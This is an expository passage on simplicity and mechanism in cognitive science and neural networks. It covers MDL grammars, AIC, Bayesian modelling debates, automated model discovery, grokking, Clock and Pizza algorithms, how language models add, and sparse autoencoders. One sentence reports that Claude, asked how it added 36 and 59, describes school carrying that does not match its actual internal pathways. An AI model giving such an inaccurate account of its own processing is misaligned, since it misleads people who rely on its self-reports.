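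People might remember a regular list better without storing it more compactly. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* notes that Mathy and Feldman found better memory for lists of digits with rising or falling runs, but did not explain how compression would work. People might instead store a faded copy of the whole list and use familiar patterns to repair it during recall. Compression should leave more room for the other items on the list, while repair should help only with the items in the pattern. The paper's own experiments with words suggested repair for familiar pairs and compression for familiar groups of three, so which one people use may depend on how much space compression would save.

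In linguistics, Roni Katzir and Ezer Rasin have revived the idea that children look for short grammars. Chomsky's evaluation measure counted only the symbols in the grammar, which can favour rules that are too general. For example, French speakers may drop the last consonant of "table" but not the "l" of "parle". A rule that lets speakers drop any such consonant at the end of a word is shorter than one that also mentions the preceding sound, so it scores better on Chomsky's measure even though it is wrong. A child who never hears "parle" without its "l" has no explicit correction to rely on.

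Minimising the full description length, L(H) + L(D|H), avoids this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general rule takes 20 bits and the restricted rule 28. For each word that a rule allows to lose its consonant, the description needs one more bit to record whether it did. After 40 words like "table" and 60 like "parle", the description is 20 + 100 = 120 bits long with the general rule. With the restricted rule it is 28 + 40 = 68 bits, because that rule already determines what happens to words like "parle".

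Katzir, Rasin and their colleagues have built simulated learners that acquire optional rules and rules that interact by searching for the shortest description. If children learned this way, the linguist's inference would be sound, because children would be looking for the shortest description too. The simulations show that this method can work on small samples of language, but not that children use it.

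Even if children do use it, the linguist has to measure length as they do. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, modelled people who learn melodies by building a library of reusable patterns. For a candidate program π, the model's learner tries to keep down

(notes reproduced wrongly) + β × (length of π, given the library),

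where β sets the price of memory. The notes D, E, F, G become "go up three steps from D". Once a pattern is in the library, the learner can refer to it briefly, so the same melody can be cheap for one person and expensive for another who heard different melodies first. The learner also considers a limited number of candidates and may never find the shortest.

In the experiment, people's recall mistakes tended to simplify the melodies, and people slowed down where the model placed a boundary between programs. The pauses are particularly useful evidence because a person who had stored the notes as a plain list would have no reason to pause there. An outsider who calculated the shortest description of each melody from scratch might put the boundaries in the wrong places.

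Mistakes on harder problems also provide evidence. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, and apply it to a new grid. The researchers had a language model edit the program for the correct rule until the program reproduced a person's wrong answer. This worked for about half of the wrong answers they considered.

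On the puzzles for which people had written programs, the programs for wrong answers were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. The method cannot make a program longer, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened programs by 5.2%. The difference suggests that people settle on simpler rules than the puzzles require. In one puzzle, the correct rule must search eight rotations and reflections, while common mistakes fit a program that always uses the same one.

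But a typical wrong answer had two different programs that reproduced it, and LeGris and colleagues say that their programs do not by themselves describe how people arrived at a rule. The tendency towards simplicity describes a pattern across many people and puzzles, so it gives only a modest reason to prefer the shorter program for a particular answer.

### Predictive accuracy and truth

Scientists have another good reason to prefer simple models, which is that they often predict better. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit accidents in the data that won't occur again. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, corrects for this. If a model has k adjustable parameters and gives the data a maximum probability of L, its score is

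AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

and lower scores are better. For example, a model with three parameters and ln L = −100 scores 206, while one with five parameters and ln L = −99 scores 208. The larger model fits slightly better, but not by enough to justify its two extra parameters.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in work that began with Malcolm Forster in the 1990s, argued that this kind of reasoning justifies simplicity for the limited purpose of prediction. AIC estimates how accurately a model will predict new data from the same source, and a false model can predict such data better than a true one. Suppose a farmer measures a few plants in each of two cornfields. The average heights in the two fields almost certainly differ, but a model that treats them as equal may predict the heights of other plants better than one that estimates two averages from a small sample.

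Sober also pointed out that AIC can't be a measure of how probable a model is. Every straight line is a parabola with zero curvature, so the hypothesis that the true curve is a straight line can't be more probable than the hypothesis that it is a parabola. AIC often gives the straight-line model a better score anyway, and this is appropriate because its purpose is prediction.

*Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) tested how well such scores identify a mechanism in psychology by simulating data from several models of decision-making and checking which model each score selected. When the data came from the fullest model in one family, the scores often selected a reduced version of it. The study also used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of ln n per parameter for n observations, where AIC adds 2. AIC did slightly better at identifying the full model, as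 one might expect from its smaller penalty.

Even with a lot of data, the model that best predicts behaviour may not be the one that produced it. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used artificial vision systems, one at a time, to simulate people's judgements of which of three pictures is the odd one out. It then adjusted all the systems to fit the simulated judgements. The system that had produced the judgements predicted best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgements, because the adjustments made some of the other systems very good imitators.

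In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), including Grünwald and Gigerenzer, treat parsimony as a stand-in for other things scientists want from a model, such as accuracy, ease of interpretation and low use of resources. They conclude that scientific progress sometimes needs more complex models. If parsimony is a stand-in, a scientist who wants the true mechanism should ask whether it is a good stand-in for that, and Sober's argument gives no general reason to think it is.

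### Errors caused by economical storage

An economical mechanism may be recognizable from the errors it makes when it leaves information out. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked students in San Diego to indicate the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most indicated northeast, but Reno is to the northwest, because the California coast slants so far east as it runs south that San Diego is further east than Reno.

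The students apparently knew that California is west of Nevada and inferred that a city in California must be west of a city in Nevada. Storing the relation between the states is very economical, since for ten cities in each state it replaces 100 separate directions between cities with one. But it produces errors where the border bends. Someone who had stored the true direction from San Diego to Reno would not place San Diego west of Reno, so the students' answers fit the more economical mechanism better.

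Stevens and Coupe also used invented maps, which students could not have learned about in geography lessons. People made more errors when the relation between two regions conflicted with the relation between the cities inside them. If such an error had a probability of 0.6 under shared storage and 0.1 under separate storage, each independent case would multiply the odds in favor of shared storage by six. These probabilities are again hypothetical, but they show how the more economical description can gain support from the ratio of the two probabilities, without help from the prior.

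People who make these errors may still store something about individual cities. They might vaguely remember where Reno is and shift their answer towards the middle of Nevada. That would be redundant storage combined with a rule for dealing with uncertainty. Ruling it out would require showing that people make the same error about cities whose positions they know well, as measured by other tests.

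### The dispute over Bayesian models

Many compact models of thought assume that people have prior beliefs and revise them by Bayes' theorem, as in Oaksford and Chater's analysis of the four cards. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised the more ambitious of these Bayesian models for what they called "Bayesian Fundamentalism", the view that one can explain behaviour by showing that it is a rational response to the environment, without studying representations or processes.

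Jones and Love compared this kind of Bayesian modelling with behaviourism, which had also tried to do without internal mechanisms. They complained that Bayesian modellers rarely measured the environment to which behaviour was supposed to be a rational response. They also argued that Bayes' theorem explains little, because it only combines a prior with the evidence. The interesting predictions come from the hypotheses and priors, which the modeller chooses. If one set fails, the modeller can try another and still call the result rational.

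Bayes' theorem fits on one line, but a full description of a model that uses it must also include the hypotheses and their priors. All of this counts toward L(H), the length of the model's description. A Bayesian model may still be the shortest available, but the theorem alone doesn't show that.

Chater, Griffiths, Joshua Tenenbaum and other leading Bayesians replied that the fundamentalists did not exist. They said they had always wanted to connect Marr's levels, and that analyzing the problem people face helps narrow the search for a mechanism. Some had already worked on models that approximate Bayesian inference with few resources. For example, Adam Sanborn, Griffiths and Daniel Navarro described a learner that keeps only a few hypotheses and updates them after each example. Early examples can eliminate a hypothesis that later ones would have supported, so the order of examples affects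 what the learner learns, as it does with people. An exact Bayesian learner that treats the examples as interchangeable would not show this effect.

That is a good answer for models that make such predictions about the process, but not for a model whose only support is that people's average answers are close to the rational ones, since many processes would produce the same averages. Jones and Love wanted researchers to treat the hypotheses and priors in a Bayesian model as claims about what people represent, and to test those claims separately. The two sides were close on this point, and later work on resource rationality is partly an attempt to carry out such tests.

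### Searching for compact models automatically

Until recently, psychologists devised candidate models by hand and usually compared only a few. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to propose and repeatedly revise short programs that predict choices in a task where people and animals learn which options are rewarded. The resulting programs predicted behaviour better than the best existing models for each of three species. The researchers present the programs as hypotheses about cognition.

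Other groups search in different ways. The method in *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* fits a recurrent network to behaviour, then looks for short equations that describe it. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), which covers equations in general, describes a program that tries every equation up to a certain size. The program is therefore guaranteed not to miss a shorter one, but it takes about 200 hours of processor time for expressions with up to ten parts. The paper adds that changing the definition of accuracy or complexity changes which equations best balance the two.

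Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, modelled choices with very small networks instead of equations. On the animal tasks, networks with two to four units predicted choices better than any of the more than 30 standard models tested. On the human tasks, networks with 5 to 20 units did best, compared with more than ten standard models. These networks are economical only in the number of quantities they track. A network with one or two units summarises past experience in one or two quantities, but it needs 40 to 80 adjustable parameters to specify how those quantities change, while the standard models need between two and ten parameters.

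Ji-An and colleagues simulated choices with a known model and fitted networks to those choices. The networks predicted them as well as the model itself did, so a good fit can't show that an animal works like the network. But the best network in these tests tracked the same number of quantities as the true model, so the method seems better at showing how much of the past an animal's choices depend on than how the animal stores that information.

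In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) choose explicitly among well-fitting models. They searched for programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents. For each kind of player, many programs of different complexity predicted almost equally well. The researchers chose the simplest one that scored within 0.005 of the best, measuring simplicity with a formula that software engineers use to estimate how hard a program is to understand.

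The program chosen for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also records which move tends to follow which. This fits the game results, since Gemini won more often than people did against some of the opponents with more complicated habits. But people's choices may also be noisier, and noise hides fine detail, so the same selection rule could choose a simpler program for people even if they were tracking more. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their programs are the true mechanisms. Their measure of simplicity is about the reader's effort, so there is no reason it should match any demand on the player.

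A model can score well without being a possible mechanism. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built a search that rejects impossible models, such as those that use a person's choice to predict that same choice. When they removed this check in one set of searches, the average BIC improved from 221 to 199, but 14.3% of the accepted models gave different predictions from identical inputs, and 2.3% used the choice they were supposed to predict.

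With the check in place, their search found a rival to a standard model of learning. In the standard model, people differ in how much they learn from good and from bad surprises. The new model has one learning rate but lets the value of unchosen options fade. It predicts that the longer people have left an option alone, the slower they will be to switch to it when it becomes the best one. Testing that prediction would be more informative than another small improvement in BIC, because the two models make different predictions here. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that some new predictions from short programs found by a similar search held up when the researchers reanalysed existing data.

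The search may also favour some models for reasons unrelated to the people in the experiment. In *auto-psych* (2026), an automated system was tested on whether it could rediscover models that had been used to generate data. It seemed to do better with deliberately unhuman models than with psychological ones, and the paper suggests that the unhuman models may have been easier to find because they were quite simple. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that language models inherit biases from their training data. A language model trained on many psychology papers may propose familiar mechanisms first, and a limited search may end before it tries others.

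*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tests automated scientists in artificial universes whose laws the researchers already know. It scores prediction and recovery of the mechanism separately, and calls a law that predicts well but has the wrong form a "predictive alternative". Researchers can't score recovery this way outside such universes, because they don't have the true law to compare with.

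For some players in the rock-paper-scissors study, however, researchers can examine more than moves. Wang and colleagues suggest looking inside the language models for the components of their programs. One of these models, GPT OSS 120B, has publicly available weights, so researchers could search its internal activity for a count of the opponent's moves, change that count, and see whether the model plays differently.

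## Whether trained networks settle on compact algorithms

A neural network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, add up the results and pass the total through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, so researchers have to look for it in the activations, the numbers that the units produce for a given input. A feature is a pattern of activations that represents some property of the input, such as a number being even. A circuit is a group of the network's parts that together carry out a task.

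Researchers test a proposed circuit by changing or removing an internal part to see what the behaviour depends on. In ablation, they set an activation to zero or to its average value. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the network into another. If copying an activation from a run on 3 + 4 into a run on 5 + 4 changes the answer from 9 to 7, that activation carried information about the first number.

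Whether we can infer how a system computes from its simplest description depends on what shaped the system. Training shapes a network, so a training process that favours simple solutions might justify the inference.

### What simplicity bias measures

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a small network with seven inputs and one output, all either 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 zeros and ones completely describes what such a network does, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible lists. They set the parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each list came up. Some lists came up many times, and these were simple. If every list were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice.

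They explained this with an upper bound on the probability of a function f,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b do not depend on f. They estimated K(f) mainly by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of outputs. This tendency towards simpler functions is called simplicity bias.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether a bias towards simple functions helps networks generalise. They weakened the bias in some networks by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better on the test than guessing. Networks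 with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

The strength of the bias matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a probability per function that falls as 2⁻ᴷ only just cancels this growth. The networks with the weaker bias were still far more likely to reach a given simple function than a given complex one, but there were so many complex functions that training often ended on one of them.

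This is good evidence about functions, but both papers identify a function by its outputs alone. P(f) is the total probability of all parameter settings that produce the same list of outputs, whatever happens inside the network. For example, a network could copy its first input to the output. It could also check whether an odd number of all seven inputs are 1, check the same for the last six, and output 1 if the two results differ. Both procedures give the same 128 answers, so they have the same K(f) and count toward the same P(f).

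The direct route probably corresponds to more parameter settings than the detour, and if so, training would usually find the direct route. But that would be a separate result about procedures. Measuring K(f) can't establish it, just as the description length of a function couldn't distinguish the three adding machines.

### From memorised answers to trigonometry

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%,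 a late jump that researchers call grokking.

The network had replaced memorised answers with a procedure that uses trigonometry. It represents each number a by cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two points using the identities

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

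sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb).

Finally it gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(wₖ(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The network chooses the answer with the highest score.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a single circle would separate neighbouring answers poorly. At frequency k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the answer one higher scores 0.998. Nanda's network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer one higher scores about −2.

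A weighted sum of five cosines, each with a different frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. These interventions are strong evidence that the trigonometric formula is more than a convenient summary of the network's answers.

This network was also trained with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step unless a large value helps the network fit the examples. The trigonometric procedure formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and weight decay then removed the memorised part. Without weight decay or something similar, the network did not grok.

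Weight decay therefore supplies some of the missing justification, but it penalises large parameters rather than long procedures, and the two need not agree. The pairs used in training also could not have revealed the change, because the network answered all of them correctly both before and after. (Logan's subjects went the other way with practice, from counting through the alphabet to remembering the answers.)

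### The clock and the pizza

Other small networks learn different methods for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed and so could not multiply one input by the other. They trained both to add on a clock with 59 hours. Both networks usually placed the numbers around circles, but then used different procedures to add them.

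The standard network used a procedure like that of Nanda's network, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It adds the two angles, giving each possible answer the score

Q(Clock) = cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

The other network used a procedure they call the Pizza, which starts with the point halfway between the two numbers. That midpoint is

cos(wₖ(a − b)/2) × (cos(wₖ(a + b)/2), sin(wₖ(a + b)/2)),

so it lies in the direction of half the sum, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives the direction of the full sum in either case. The distance of the midpoint from the centre remains as an extra factor in the score:

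Q(Pizza) = |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

On an ordinary 12-hour clock with k = 1, the two procedures would give the correct answer these scores:

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on 2 + 8 because those numbers are opposite each other on a 12-hour clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is not nearly opposite on another.

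To distinguish the two networks, Zhong and colleagues first checked whether the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between a and b. It did so strongly in the network with fixed attention, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. They also calculated how slightly moving either input on the circles would change the scores. In the Pizza, moving either input has the same effect, because the scores depend only on their midpoint. The two effects were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the standard one. When the researchers restricted the network with fixed attention to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, and its errors were concentrated at particular differences between a and b. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

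The Clock has the shorter formula, but it needs multiplication, which a network can get from attention. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. Which one a network learns depends on which operations are readily available to it. In networks with intermediate designs, small changes in width or in the strength of attention could switch the network from one procedure to the other. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither, including some that did not arrange the numbers in circles.

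### A shared algorithm at a more abstract level

Defenders of compact structure can reply that the Clock and the Pizza are variants of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of units similarly favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. One group in a Pizza network favoured answers about four apart.

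This similarity is real and explains why both kinds of network need several frequencies. The shared description is at what Peacocke calls level 1.5, because it specifies the information a network draws on but not the steps. It doesn't predict which sums will be difficult for a network, because those sums differ between the Clock and the Pizza. The two networks can share this algorithm without being strongly equivalent.

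A network may also look disorderly because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found networks that seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they appeared this way because multiplication had been analysed with frequencies suited to addition. On a clock with a prime number of hours, every number except zero is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. On a seven-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. After arranging the numbers by their exponents, the paper found that the network used only a few frequencies, much as it would for addition.

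The network's parameters were the same under both analyses, and only the researchers' language had changed. This is a good reason to be cautious about negative findings, and it shows how much a search for compact structure relies on someone guessing the right language in advance.

### How language models add

Those small networks learned only one operation. Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers disagree about whether they perform it with a single algorithm.

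In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They used activation patching to find the parts of each model that affected its answers, then replaced the activations of all the other parts with their averages. The remaining circuit accounted for 96% of performance in Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely. In the later layers of that circuit, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough.

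Most of these units responded to patterns that the researchers could recognise. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or when the answer had a certain remainder. Each unit made only a small contribution, but together they favoured the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics".

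To test this, they disabled all the units for one heuristic and compared accuracy on sums where it should apply with accuracy on sums where it should not. Accuracy on the relevant sums fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and by less on the others. Disabling the units relevant to a particular sum also reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of irrelevant ones. On average, more heuristics applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had expected that it might make mistakes when too few applied. Together, the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support on the sums it got wrong.

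Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, and at Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number a by combining a itself with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one value of T, this traces a helix as a increases, so the whole pattern is called a generalised helix. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit of a, and the circle with T = 2 shows whether a is even.

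Kantamneni and Tegmark used a more demanding form of activation patching, in which they inserted the activation their formula predicted into GPT-J instead of a real one from another run. Copying the full activation for the first number raised the correct answer's score by at most 8.34. The nine-component helix raised it by 7.21, while a standard statistical summary with nine components raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the helix, because an arbitrary curve of similar complexity would not have worked.

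In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models they studied add with a form of the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention carries the helices for a and b to the end of the problem, later layers build the helix for a + b, and the last layers turn it into an answer. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which would distinguish the Clock from other methods. They also allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

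The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to even numbers is responding to a position on the circle with T = 2, and one that responds most strongly to answers ending in 5 is responding to a position on the circle with T = 10. The heuristics could therefore be rules that read from the helix and write to it. The accounts still disagree about whether the model combines numbers with one trigonometric operation that covers every pair or with many partial rules that together cover most pairs, and neither set of interventions settles this.

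To test whether the model adds a and b with the Clock algorithm or with a collection of partial rules, one could rotate its circles for a so that they represent a number with a different last digit, then check the answer for every value of b. If the model uses the Clock, the answer's last digit should change correctly every time, whereas partial rules would probably fail for some values of b. The bag-of-heuristics explanation also covers more kinds of arithmetic. For integer division and for multiplying by 1.5, the helix preserved less of what GPT-J needed than the statistical summary did.

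Anthropic's account of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku combines elements of both. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate is enough to pick out 95. The researchers traced these pathways in a simplified copy of the model built from components called transcoders. They test such tracings by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

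*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had already described a similar division of labour, in which some features approximate the size of the answer and others handle properties such as whether it is even. Both descriptions are compact, but neither describes the method children learn at school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that when asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one. That method correctly predicts Claude's answer, but it doesn't match the pathways the researchers found.

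Carrying has been difficult to locate in other models too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used three interventions and found no simple causal account of carrying. Replacing a model's written working changed its answers, but altering the internal activity thought to represent carrying gave unclear results. The paper notes that the information may still be somewhere in the network.

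Clear internal representations don't guarantee that a network has learned a general procedure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic. The model's activations clearly represented the last digits of the two numbers, but hardly represented the last digit of their sum. When the researchers improved this representation, the model still failed on numbers with more digits than it had seen in training. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes whether models use heuristics or more structured algorithms as an open question. These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may well add differently.

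### Counting months with an ordinary adder

According to the interpretability company Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes this as a general method that Llama uses for cyclic concepts. The most economical method would be to add on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2, without going through 14.

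A model that only handled months would not need the detour through 14. But if a model that also counts hours and days of the week added on circles, it would need a separate circle for each. One ordinary adder can serve them all if the model learns the conversions. Llama's procedure may therefore be economical for the whole model even though it is not the shortest one for this task. A researcher who looked for the shortest description of each task separately would predict several circular adders and miss the shared ordinary one.

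Reuse of this kind is some of the best evidence for compact structure in language models, because a model could answer questions about months correctly without it. But reuse may have limits. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that a circuit that works for simple text prompts fails on word problems and code, apparently because those tasks need additional circuit parts.

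### Orbits without forces

Newton's law of gravity is a famous example of an economical description. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, and this one formula is enough to work out the orbits of planets around any star. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did very accurately, and then asked whether it had learned the law.

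Their method, an inductive bias probe, gives a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and tests how it extrapolates. A network that already represents the forces on planets should easily learn to predict them and should extrapolate in line with Newton's law. This network did not, and when the researchers searched for an equation to describe the forces it predicted, they got what they called a "nonsensical force law".

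The result shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence for Newton's law inside a network, but it doesn't show that the network has no compact procedure at all. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had described each orbit as an ellipse, with the sun at one focus:

r = p/(1 + e cos θ),

where r is the planet's distance from the sun, θ is its angle from the point of closest approach, and p and e are constants for that planet. A network that sees many earlier positions could fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, without representing any force. It would then fail a test for Newton's law while using a description that is just as short for a single orbit. Vafa and colleagues themselves asked what the network's extrapolations do favour, if not known physics.

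*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces failed to appear even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, the units into which such networks divide their data, so more data of the same kind did not solve the problem. The paper investigates whether building certain preferences into the network can guide it from Kepler's description to Newton's. If so, the law a network learns depends on its design as well as on which law best compresses the data.

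### The same picture from two networks

Training sometimes seems to produce a network that is disorganised inside, even when a well-organised one could produce the same output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture by taking the position of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Others learned to produce the same pictures through ordinary training.

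The bred and trained networks produced matching outputs but had very different internal structures. In the bred network for a picture of a skull, units corresponded to recognisable parts or symmetries, and changing a single connection could alter one aspect of the picture in a sensible way. In the trained network, similar changes tended to distort the whole skull. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent under observation alone and still respond differently to intervention.

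Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind of representation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because properties that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, including in large models.

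A single picture is weak support for such a broad claim. A network that only has to reproduce one skull gains nothing from encoding the skull's symmetry as a general rule. The bred networks, by contrast, had ancestors that drew many other pictures, and their breeders may have favoured those that changed in interesting ways. Language models face a far greater variety of tasks. Llama's use of one adder for both months and numbers counts against the hypothesis, but the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found look more like fractured knowledge, because some of them fail to respond to sums that fit their pattern.

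## When interpretability methods reward economy

A language model has too many parameters to inspect one at a time, so researchers looking for its circuits train a second, simpler system to describe the model, or disable parts of the model until only a small circuit is left. Both approaches reward economy by design. The simpler system scores better when it uses few parts for each input, and a small circuit counts as a better explanation than a large one. A compact mechanism found this way may therefore reflect how the model computes or only how the method selects explanations.

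### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Single units in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Because only a few concepts are present at a time, the model can use many more directions than it has units, with some overlap between them. Researchers call this superposition.

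A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these directions again. It converts the activations x at one place in the model into a long list of features a, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

a = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂.

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and the whole set of directions is the autoencoder's dictionary. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise

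‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features),

averaged over many pieces of text. The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the price of an active feature. (The number of active features changes in jumps, so in practice training uses a smooth substitute or fixes the number in advance.)

A transcoder has the same form, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. The features of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Researchers can substitute transcoders for the original layers to get a replacement model whose circuits are easier to trace. They used a model of this kind to find the two pathways by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

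The interpretability researcher Chris Olah thinks that he and others underestimated how much changed when they moved from autoencoders to transcoders. Olah (2025) explains in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that an autoencoder describes what a model's activations contain, while a transcoder replaces a computation and may produce the right output by a different mechanism. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it matches both the model's outputs and the mechanism that produces them.

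The sparsity term counts the parts active for one input. By this measure, the table machine was the most economical of the three adding machines because it used only one of its 100 entries.

### A general feature with gaps

Suppose a model represents that a word starts with S, and separately represents the word "short". Both features should be active for "short". An autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by building "starts with S" into the feature for "short" and leaving the general feature off for that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

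In a toy model of feature absorption, a general feature is present in 25% of inputs and a specific feature in 5%, always together with the general one. If the autoencoder represents them separately, an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 of these features are active per input. With absorption, the specific feature also encodes the general one when both are present. The general feature is then active only in the other 20% of inputs, and the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so any penalty on active features favours absorption, and the trained autoencoder did learn the absorbing version.

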